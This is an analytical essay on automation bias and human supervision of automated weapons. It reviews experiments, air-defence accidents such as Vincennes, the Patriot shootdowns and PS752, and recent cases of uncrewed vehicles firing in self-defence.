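Time pressure seems to make people consult automation more without necessarily changing how they solve the problem. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues had participants match missiles to targets with the help of an automated planner. Participants used the planner significantly more often when time was short, but their strategies showed no statistically significant change. They still had to settle on a plan, so this study also tests approval.

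Cummings also studied controllers who redirect the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that can receive a new target in flight. Controllers had one screen that showed every missile and target on a map, with timelines for impact and remaining fuel, and another for choosing new targets and handling messages. A test of a simple decision aid showed the potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controllers' performance. Retargeting is closer to drone defence than most laboratory tasks are, because the missile keeps flying while the controller thinks.

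The number of machines a person controls may matter less than what the person has to do with them. In trials run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commanders of drone swarms became overloaded most often when they had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were available to launch, according to IEEE Spectrum. The size of the swarm mattered less than earlier theories had suggested. Six attackers may still be harder to judge than one. A commander can give one order to fifty drones, but a supervisor has to look at each of six approaching objects to be sure that none is a helicopter.

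An aid does not always help people think faster. In a shape-sorting experiment, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that correct cues helped participants with difficult cases but did not make their decision-making more efficient.

The most recent tests with serving military operators concern AI that proposes plans. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (2025) reports that in DASH 2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment, machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without AI. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* describes a later round, in which workable plans took tens of seconds to draw up instead of minutes or tens of minutes. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported a problem with hallucinations,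 the plausible but false output that AI systems sometimes produce.

These are mostly the service's own early results, and they show how quickly machines can produce options, not how quickly people can reject the bad ones. A team that used to compare 3 plans might now have 90, which would take 15 minutes to read at ten seconds each. The team would probably look only at the few that the machine ranked highest, which leaves much of the judgment to the ranking.

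*Don't blame me* (2026) put a short deadline on human decisions about drones. Participants watched videos of drone flights until a sound signalled them to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one of the available actions or reject them all. They did not know that every action in the last trial led to a crash. The study measured how morally responsible participants felt and did not require experience with drones, so it does not test how well operators with training decide in seven seconds. It does recreate a situation that a drone's supervisor could face, in which they have formal control but almost no time and no good choice.

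### Long quiet watches

Supervising an automated weapon can also be difficult because so little happens. Someone who aims a gun by hand has to keep track of what is in the sky, but a supervisor whose machine does the aiming may have nothing to do for hours, and attention drifts. When an alarm comes, the supervisor has to work out what is going on before judging whether the machine is right, which uses up part of the veto window. Eleven seconds may be enough for a person who already knows which aircraft are nearby, but not for one who has to find out first.

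Experiments on tired operators give some idea of the risk. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats, with and without software that pointed out possible targets. At times of day when the participants were alert, the software did not improve their detection or classification. Fatigue did not reduce their ability to detect targets with the software's help, but tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, and so worse at telling when they were wrong. A supervisor in that state would be more likely to approve a mistaken shot without asking for another look.

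Experienced crews can also lose track of events when they are busy. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues reported that US Navy tactical officers sometimes lost awareness of the situation during demanding peacekeeping scenarios close to shore. The officers made the decisions themselves, using the ship's existing systems. Coastal waters full of civilian traffic are arguably a better comparison for low-level drone warfare than an empty ocean.

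A few studies test people who only watch the machines. Participants in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), recruited online, followed a drone swarm as its size changed, named the colour of a drone that had disappeared, and rated their own workload. Sudden changes in swarm size are relevant to saturation attacks, but participants were not asked to stop a drone from firing. Their practice began with a five-minute video, and a session on a home computer is a poor test of how someone would perform six hours into a night shift.

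### Training and better displays

The cadets' results are the best recent sign that training can reduce automation bias. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making, and the cadets were more sceptical of AI's accuracy than the civilians were. They also followed wrong advice less than half as often. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training caused the difference. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, the cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and people who choose a military academy may already differ from other students. A stronger test would be to give randomly chosen cadets extra training and compare them with the rest.

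Another result complicates the finding that the cadets were well calibrated. Some recommendations came with a statement that the adviser had been extensively tested, and others with a statement that testing was still under way. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Outside the experiment, it is sensible to trust a tested system more, but here the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often. The cadets had learned to trust a label that is only as reliable as the testing behind it. Supervisors might similarly trust a drone because it performed well on a test range, even though it could later meet aircraft that the tests did not include.

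Training may not make up for a confusing display. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Both companies' approaches carried risk. Pilots train for years on specific aircraft, so a short course on an armed drone is unlikely to have a stronger effect.

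*Transparent systems, opaque results* lists several things that affect how far people depend on a machine's advice: how the machine presents it, how reliable the machine is, how difficult the problem is, and whether the machine only describes the situation or also recommends an action. An automatic weapon with a human veto goes further than recommending an action, because it will act unless someone objects. The usual experiments on advice may therefore understate how hard it is to go against such a machine, though this inference needs direct testing.

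Designers have several ideas for helping people disagree with a machine when they should. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* recommends showing how uncertain an identification is and how old the data are, and letting the operator open the camera view with a single action. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Automation* discusses alerts that show the likelihood of danger, but calls for more research on whether they help. If the percentages are accurate, a supervisor might react very differently to a 55% alarm than to a 99% alarm.

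Other proposals slow people down on purpose. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in both the simulated strike and the aircraft test, participants committed to an answer before the advice arrived, and many still changed it. A pause to think would also be hard to fit into an 11-second veto window.

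### A wargame about machine speed

Laboratory tasks end when one person makes a decision, but a drone's shot may provoke a response from another country. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND Corporation report by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might change deterrence, the effort to prevent an attack by threatening consequences. It concluded that decisions by machines could lead to unintended escalation, partly because of their speed and partly because machines understand situations differently from people.

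Speed could have this effect even if every machine worked as designed. Suppose a patrol drone shoots at an aircraft that came too close, and the other side's air defences respond automatically. Two exchanges of fire could happen before either government knew about the first. A human crew might have treated the close approach as a warning and turned away, giving officials time to talk. In a confrontation like this, the drone supervisor's veto protects the aircraft's crew only if it works within seconds, while preventing a war may take hours of restraint by much more senior people.

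The game examines choices by opposing forces, not how an operator approves, vetoes or watches a machine's actions. The players know that nobody will die, and their moves also depend on the scenario and the rules its designers wrote for the machines. A wargame can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked, but playing it repeatedly would not show how often real countries would take that route. Wong and colleagues recommend running more scenarios and examining whether new weapons, and new ways of using them, could escalate a conflict. They also point to past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake.

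## Accidents with automated air defences

The crews of warships and missile batteries make decisions similar to those of supervisors who approve shots in the laboratory, but with real weapons, and their mistakes have killed several hundred people. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate air defence systems. These systems have human operators but automate much of the finding and tracking of targets. Their use provides the longest record of defensive decisions made at speed, and official inquiries have examined some of the worst of those decisions closely.

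### The Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

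| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | On the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just after take-off | Radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | 40 | About 4,000 ft | The crew sends the first radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military transponder code, and others label the aircraft an F-14 fighter; one of the ship's guns jams |
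| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 ft | The captain tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Reports of a descent reach the captain, and he decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 ft | The ship launches two missiles, which hit the aircraft 8 miles away |

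The tapes show an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned corridor and sending a civilian code, but the crew believed a fighter was diving at them.

The fighter identification probably came from equipment that an operator had left on the wrong setting. The equipment picked up codes from transponders, which are radios that reply to queries. The operator had set it to listen for replies from near Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Bandar Abbas was also a military airfield, and the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground had replied with a code that the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code appeared briefly and the ship's main system never recorded it for flight 655, but by then several people in the control room had heard the word "F-14".

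The false report of a descent is harder to explain. A crew member who relayed aircraft data told the captain's team that the altitude was falling, although his own screen would have shown it rising. He may have read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously misreads new information to fit what they expect. The captain's air-warfare adviser could have checked the altitude on his console, but he passed the reports on as fact. The large shared displays couldn't show altitude in real time.

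The captain had known about the aircraft for about 3 minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the captain effectively had less than a minute to decide, because the gunboats had most of his attention. The first report of a descent reached the captain only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

A smaller American ship nearby, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft did not threaten his ship, partly because it was not heading for him and was emitting no radar signals. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a civilian flight. The captain of the Vincennes had more reason to worry, since the aircraft was coming towards him and had not answered any warning. Still, the available data could be interpreted as something other than an attack.

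Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought that the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was defending the crew, but his argument exposes a serious problem with assuming that unidentified aircraft are hostile. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that month, so the rule overestimated the chance that an unknown aircraft was an enemy.

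Aegis worked, and Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. This makes the accident hard to treat as a simple warning against automation, but it doesn't clear the designers. Crowe recommended better displays, and *Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on military accidents, uses the Vincennes as one of four cases to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software contribute to accidents that investigators tend to blame on crews.

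The inquiry has limits because the US military was judging itself. Crowe held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight, and no officer or sailor faced discipline, as Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. The crew said in their warnings that the ship was in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an American diplomatic history association, places it in Iranian waters. Crowe also first told the public that the aircraft was diving outside its corridor, as Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported, and that account might have gone uncorrected without the tapes.

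An earlier failure to fire had also shaped the captain's decision. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. Afterwards, the Navy told its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first, which lowered the threshold for firing on anyone who flew near an American ship. Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons for the decision to fire on flight 655.

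### The Patriot shootings in 2003

The Patriot accidents during the invasion of Iraq came closer to a machine defending itself. Patriot's main job there was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, the batteries had no general air-defence role. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

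At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, an American air defence battery destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that the Americans had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the Tornado's identification transponder had failed. The battery therefore got no friendly reply when it queried the aircraft.

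The British board of inquiry said the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It also thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire a little longer, because the jet's flight path was changing.

The American inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If a crew follows its rules and kills two allies, the rules deserve most of the scrutiny. The British board's contributory factors included the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for engaging them and Patriot's firing doctrine, according to *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403*, a user-edited Aviation Safety Network entry. Broader criteria match more real missiles, but also more aircraft descending towards a runway near the radar.

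On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Two batteries had misidentified his jet as an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Investigators found that soldiers had violated launch procedures this time, but their public summary did not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet. It is therefore hard to tell how much the software and the crews each contributed to the accident.

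The Defense Science Board looked for causes common to the accidents. The military's identification system "performed very poorly", as it already had in many exercises. Batteries had weak links with other radars and aircraft, and sometimes with their own headquarters, so crews had little information beyond their own screens. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft outnumbered the enemy missiles that Patriots engaged by more than 4,000 to 1.

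An American aircraft armed to destroy air defences also fired on an American Patriot battery in the same war, after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Poor identification endangered the people who ran the batteries as well as pilots.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 a few minutes after take-off, killing all 176 people aboard. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq. Its air defences were on alert for retaliation, but it had kept its airspace open to civilian flights.

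Iran's civil aviation authority published the official account in 2021. The unit was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle that carries a radar and short-range missiles. Its crew had moved it and failed to realign it with north, so the directions it showed were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran's main airport therefore appeared to be approaching the city from the south-west. The operator reported the target, but his message did not reach the command centre. He fired less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, without the permission his orders required. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

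In this account, the radar detected a real aircraft and correctly measured its position relative to the vehicle. People supplied the wrong reference direction, and a person then judged the aircraft hostile. The lost message also removed the only check by someone who might have had a list of departing flights. Requiring permission to fire was the right kind of rule for a broken link, because no reply should have meant no shot. The rule failed because the weapon did not enforce it, so the operator could fire anyway.

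Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and for three days it had denied shooting the aircraft down. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, produced its own assessment in 2021. Its investigators found no evidence of a premeditated attack but considered Iran's explanation incomplete. They held the operator responsible for the shot and senior officials responsible for leaving the airspace open. Iran's account of an alignment error may well be true, but outsiders have had much less access to the evidence than Fogarty had to the Vincennes tapes.

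### Accidents in exercises

Some automated guns have hit the wrong target with no enemy present. In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri. The ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, hit the A-6. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that an officer gave the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. The gun could not distinguish the intended target from the crewed aircraft towing it.

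A setting can prevent that kind of mistake if somebody uses it correctly. When the Vincennes shot down flight 655, the ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on.

In October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of position and fired during a South African army exercise, killing nine soldiers. Early press reports pointed to a possible computer fault, but the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The accident is poor evidence of a robot weapon choosing to attack, though commentators have often presented it that way. It does support keeping people out of the arc that a powered gun could cover if something broke.

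### Recent shootings of American jets

An accident in December 2024 shared several features with the older ones. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was operating in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, defending against attacks by the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Gettysburg mistook two of the carrier's F/A-18 jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired two missiles at them. One missile hit a jet, whose crew ejected and were rescued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The other narrowly missed.

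The Navy published its 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that the investigators found a rapid series of mistakes and a longer pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Task & Purpose reported that they called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and thought people at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy's summary, reprinted by Seawaves, cites a lack of joint training before the deployment. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship was a week into its Red Sea operations and fired hours after American strikes on the Houthis and a Houthi response.

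The Gettysburg and the Vincennes were the same class of ship, with versions of the same combat system, yet the Navy judged their captains very differently. The Gettysburg's targets were American jets returning to their own carrier, so its captain had more ways to identify them. In both cases, though, the causes began well before the last few minutes, and a report that focused only on the captain would leave most of them uncorrected for the next crew.

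Less is known about the three American F-15Es lost over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences, confirmed that all six crew members had survived, and left the cause to an investigation. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, people familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, although CENTCOM's wording suggests a missile battery.

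Binnie (2026) reported in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* that, in June, masked men on Iranian state television claimed to be pilots whose raid had caused the confusion. Iran had an obvious motive to broadcast the claim. If a Kuwaiti pilot did fire, the incident was a case of mistaken identity in crowded airspace and is not evidence about automated ground defences.

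### Whether the crews were really in control

After the 2003 shootings, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked for a study of human performance because, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, friendly fire made up an unacceptable 18% of Patriot engagements. Hawley, who led the study, drew on more than 35 years of work with Army air defence in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

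He gives two main reasons. Engineers automated the tasks they could and left people with the rest, without asking whether anyone could do that job well. The Army then trained crews in routines that rewarded speed and taught them to trust the machine. A Patriot operator's job changed from working out what was in the sky to watching a system that usually did so correctly. People are bad at that kind of watching, and it easily leads to automation bias. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that supports him. The briefing said that after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

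Hawley argues that supervising a highly automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a simpler one, because the supervisor has to recognise the unusual case in which the software is wrong. With a poorly trained crew, an automated weapon is in practice fully automatic. The crew's rank or legal authority therefore matters less than whether they could have identified the Tornado correctly.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), which Drone Wars UK co-published, examines 28 air defence systems and several well-known failures, including the destruction of flight 752. Bode and Watts argue more broadly that decades of developing and using such systems have gradually reduced people's control over particular shots. Operators remain present, but they often lack the time, information or understanding of the machine needed to question it. Because armies have used these systems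 for so long without much objection, this limited supervision has become a precedent for what counts as acceptable human control.

The Patriot shootings fit the argument well. The software classified a friendly jet as a missile, and people the Army had trained to trust the software accepted the classification. The Vincennes fits less well, since the captain personally turned the firing key and had held fire a minute or two earlier. His crew also made errors that the data system did not. If the Iranian account is accurate, the operator at Tehran seems to have had too much freedom to fire.

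Bode and Watts could reply that a captain who acts on false information has only nominal control too. That is reasonable if control means being able to bring about the intended result, but it makes their claim less specific to automation, because commanders acted on false reports long before they had computers. Their argument is stronger if narrowed to the use of existing air defences as a precedent. A government that cites these systems as proof that human supervision works should have to show that the supervisors could have stopped a mistaken shot, and the Patriot inquiries are evidence that some could not.

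### What nobody counts

The Patriots that killed three allied airmen also stopped Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board reported that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. No missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A single missile can kill many people, as one did in February 1991, when a timing error in a Patriot's software let an Iraqi Scud through to a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. Nobody knows how many people the nine engagements saved, but it could easily be more than the three airmen killed.

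Faster weapons have also saved ships. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used a Phalanx to destroy a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. A missile flying at 250 m/s covers that distance in six to seven seconds, which leaves a crew no time to discuss whether to fire.

The Patriots' error rate depends on the denominator. The Army's 18% is 2 wrongly shot aircraft out of 11 engagements; the other 9 targets were the missiles. Two aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,500. The Defense Science Board suggested counting the times a friendly aircraft came under a Patriot's radar, which could have been millions, given about 60 batteries and so many flights.

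All three figures describe the same two accidents. A pilot would want to know the risk per flight, while a supervisor who has just seen the machine recommend a shot would want to know how many such recommendations are wrong. These two figures differ so much because real threats were rare. False engagements occurred on only 0.005% of sorties but made up nearly a fifth of all engagements, which is the base-rate problem from the earlier calculations in an actual war. With only eleven engagements, the long-run share of wrong shots could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to about 52%, assuming the engagements were independent.

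Even successes can be hard to count, because an interceptor that explodes near a missile may not have stopped the warhead. Armies and manufacturers also have good reason to describe uncertain results as successes. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviewed a long public dispute about Patriot's record in 1991, which two official Army studies and an analysis by two MIT scientists had assessed.

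Correct decisions to hold fire are almost entirely missing from the public record. The day before the Vincennes accident, USS Halsey warned away an Iranian F-14 without shooting, but Crowe mentioned this only because he was reviewing the accident. Crews also identified many airliners correctly, and hardly any of those cases were recorded publicly. Mistaken shots can go unrecorded too, because if a gun fires at a bird or empty sky, nobody dies and there is probably no inquiry.

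A useful record would list every object that a system tracked, every shot it recommended, what the crew did, what the object turned out to be, and whether the system was in automatic or manual mode. Without the mode, nobody can compare how often the machines and the people make mistakes under similar conditions. The accident reports can show how a failure happens, but not whether a supervised weapon kills fewer people than an unsupervised one.

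### What carries over to drones

People made many of the errors in these accidents. A crew member misreported an altitude, an operator left his equipment set to receive signals from the wrong place, a crew misaligned a radar and an officer gave an order too soon. Other failures came from the equipment and its design, such as the transponder on the Tornado, Patriot's threat criteria and the lack of altitude on the Vincennes's large displays. Blaming only the people or only the equipment usually leaves out part of the cause. The Vincennes crew misread good data, for example, but better displays would have made the mistake easier to catch.

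An automatic drone would not panic or shout over a radio circuit. A machine with access to the Vincennes's data would have detected that flight 655 was climbing, but it might still have fired. The airliner was heading for the ship and had not answered any warnings, and Crowe pointed out that an attacker might use a civilian code as a disguise. The result would have depended on how much weight the machine's designers gave to each sign. Patriot's designers had made such choices years before the Tornado took off, and its operators could not have corrected them by staying calm.

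The errors that people made before the final minute apply most directly to drones, because people also align a drone's sensors, choose its threat criteria and decide what it should assume about an unknown aircraft. A drone moves and turns, so an alignment error like the one at Tehran could arise in flight, for example if jamming corrupts its navigation. No crew would be beside the drone to notice the error from the position of the sun.

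A drone may be worse at identifying aircraft than Patriot and Aegis, which shot down friendly and civilian aircraft despite having large radars and dedicated equipment for querying transponders. A small drone may have only a camera. Even if it can query an approaching aircraft, getting no reply is weak evidence of hostility because a friendly transponder can fail, as happened with the Tornado. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery "can be very much alone", and a drone that has lost its control link is also more isolated than any battery with a crew and a telephone.

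The reasons for firing apply much less to a drone that guards only itself. The captain of the Vincennes was responsible for everyone aboard his ship, and an anti-radiation missile aimed at a Patriot radar could have killed soldiers nearby. Even if either crew's decision was reasonable, it would not justify giving a lone drone the same firing threshold.

Warnings are also less useful when a drone has only seconds to decide. In 20 seconds, it could send one or two. The Vincennes sent eight over about five minutes, on a military and a civilian frequency, and the Sides sent one more on the civilian frequency. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy with take-off to be listening to the civilian frequency. Several of the warnings were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "F-14", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer them. A warning can also put people in danger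 when a pilot obeys it. Less than a month before flight 655, the crew of USS Halyburton ordered a British Airways flight near Dubai to turn away from their ship. The pilot obeyed, and the turn brought his aircraft into a near miss with another airliner.

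## Uncrewed vehicles that have fired in defence

No public evidence confirms that a drone has killed anyone in its own defence without a person choosing the target. Uncrewed vehicles have fired at crewed aircraft that were attacking them, and Ukrainian drone boats have probably killed helicopter crews this way, but people appear to have chosen those targets. Drones that chose their own targets have also reportedly killed people, but in attacks rather than in self-defence.

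| Case | Purpose | Who chose the target | Reported result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Predator and Iraqi jet, December 2002 | Self-defence | Remote crew | Missile missed, drone lost | Drone video obtained by the press |
| Ukrainian sea drones and Mi-8 helicopters, December 2024 | Self-defence during a battle | Apparently remote operators | Two helicopters shot down | Military claim with video, partly confirmed by Russian bloggers |
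| Ukrainian sea drones and Su-30 jet, May 2025 | Unclear | Apparently remote operators | At least one jet shot down | Military claim |
| Interceptor drones, 2025–2026 | Mostly defence of others | Pilot | Targets are mostly uncrewed | Claims by manufacturers and officials |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Attack | Software, near a place people chose | Three civilians killed | Wreckage analysis and a press investigation |
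| Bakhmut, 2024 | Attack | Reportedly software, but disputed | About two soldiers killed | One manufacturer's claim |

### A Predator and an Iraqi jet

On 23 December 2002, an American Predator drone was on a reconnaissance mission over southern Iraq when an Iraqi fighter attacked it. CBS News' *Iraqi Jet, U.S. Spy-Plane Dogfight* describes video from the drone's camera. The Iraqi jet appears as a white blip and fires a missile, the Predator fires one back, and the missiles' trails pass each other. The Predator's missile missed, and the drone was lost.

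A person controlled the drone throughout. Predator crews fly the aircraft from a ground control station, according to the U.S. Air Force's *First Predator strike takes out anti-air threat*. The pilot was hundreds of kilometres away and could not look around as a pilot in a cockpit can. StrategyPage's *Iraq* (2002) gave this as one reason the drone was an easy target.

The video is good evidence because it shows who fired first. The Pentagon's account that day, *Iraqi Plane Shoots Down American Predator Unmanned Aircraft* (Rhem, 2002), reported only that Iraqi aircraft had fired on the drone and that it was "assumed lost". It did not mention the Predator's missile, so anyone relying on it would not have known that the drone had shot back.

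Later accounts differ on why the missile missed. It was a Stinger, a small heat-seeking missile that soldiers usually fire from the shoulder. Guinness World Records' *First aerial battle involving an unmanned aerial vehicle* says the Iraqi jet's missile diverted the Stinger. StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003) says the Predator couldn't get a good shot, and that tests had found the Stinger a poor weapon for air combat. The US Air Force was by then considering the larger Sidewinder missile for the Predator's successor.

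Shooting back was unlikely to save the drone. It flew at less than 100 miles per hour, and CBS News reported that its missiles had a shorter range than the Iraqi ones. PBS (2002) put the drone's price at $3.7 million. By the earlier cost rule, the shot was worth only a small fraction of that price, but a hit could have killed the Iraqi pilot.

### Sea drones and the crews they shot down

On 31 December 2024, a Ukrainian Magura V5 drone boat shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter near Cape Tarkhankut in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service. The boat carried R-73s, short-range missiles that fighter jets normally fire at other aircraft. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian sea drone downs Russian helicopter in historic first (video)* (2024) reports that HUR's video shows the helicopter shooting at the drones before a missile hits it. If the video shows events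 in order, the boat fired in self-defence.

HUR first claimed one helicopter destroyed and another damaged. Two days later it raised the claim to two destroyed and a third damaged, according to *Ukrainian Maritime Drone Takes Down Two Russian Mi-8 Helicopters Near Crimea* (Litnarovych, 2025), an article from a Ukrainian state-backed outlet. HUR's claims deserve caution because it was reporting its own success and chose which video to release. But Litnarovych also reports that Fighterbomber, a channel run by a Russian serviceman, acknowledged the loss of "crews". He had little reason to invent Russian losses, so his post is stronger evidence of deaths than HUR's announcement.

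The evidence that a person chose the target is less direct. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reports historic strike* (2024) relays a statement from HUR that credits soldiers from its special unit Group 13 with hitting the helicopter using the drone. This is some evidence of a human decision, because HUR had good reason to advertise a boat that could fight by itself. Rozouvan's *Ukraine says Magura V5 USV downed Russian Mi-8 helicopter with adapted AAM* describes an image of a helicopter in the drone's cross-hairs, but that image would look much the same whether an operator or a tracking program had put the cross-hairs there.

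In May 2025, HUR claimed that Magura-7 boats had shot down at least one Russian Su-30, a two-seat fighter jet, during a Ukrainian drone attack on the naval base at Novorossiysk. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported that the boats used infrared-guided missiles and that, if the claim was accurate, this would be the first time a naval drone had destroyed a combat aircraft. It is harder to call this self-defence, because the boats belonged to an attacking force and the claim does not establish that the jet had attacked them first.

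These cases matter because an uncrewed boat fired at equipment with people inside it. Calling the helicopter a materiel target would not have made its crew any safer. There was apparently no sensor error, since the boat's operators wanted to hit a Russian military helicopter and HUR's evidence suggests that they did.

If the Mi-8 had destroyed the boat, Ukraine would have lost an uncrewed vessel. The boat could have gone on to attack a ship, so the helicopter's crew may well have been the ones protecting people. Ukraine's operators were at war with that crew and had reasons to shoot beyond saving the boat. A peacetime patrol drone would not have those reasons, even if it carried the same missile.

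### Interceptors that finish the chase themselves

Interceptor drones defend people and equipment by hitting other drones. Some use automatic terminal guidance, in which software steers the drone through the last part of its flight after a pilot has picked a target. Ramming an attacker doesn't protect the interceptor itself, so most of these cases belong under defence of others. Shaheds and similar drones have nobody aboard, so intercepting them avoids the risk to people aboard the target that the sea-drone cases raise, provided the target really is a drone.

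Many interceptors still rely on a pilot. *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) includes a photograph of a Ukrainian soldier remotely controlling a P1-SUN interceptor on 1 September 2026.

Reporters have watched a related strike drone use terminal guidance. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose guidance unit controls the last 500 metres of a drone's flight. An employee drove an old car along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car on his screen, a red flash showed that the drone had locked on, and he let go of the control stick while the drone flew itself to the car. The company's head of testing said its software learned from combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and "flying objects".

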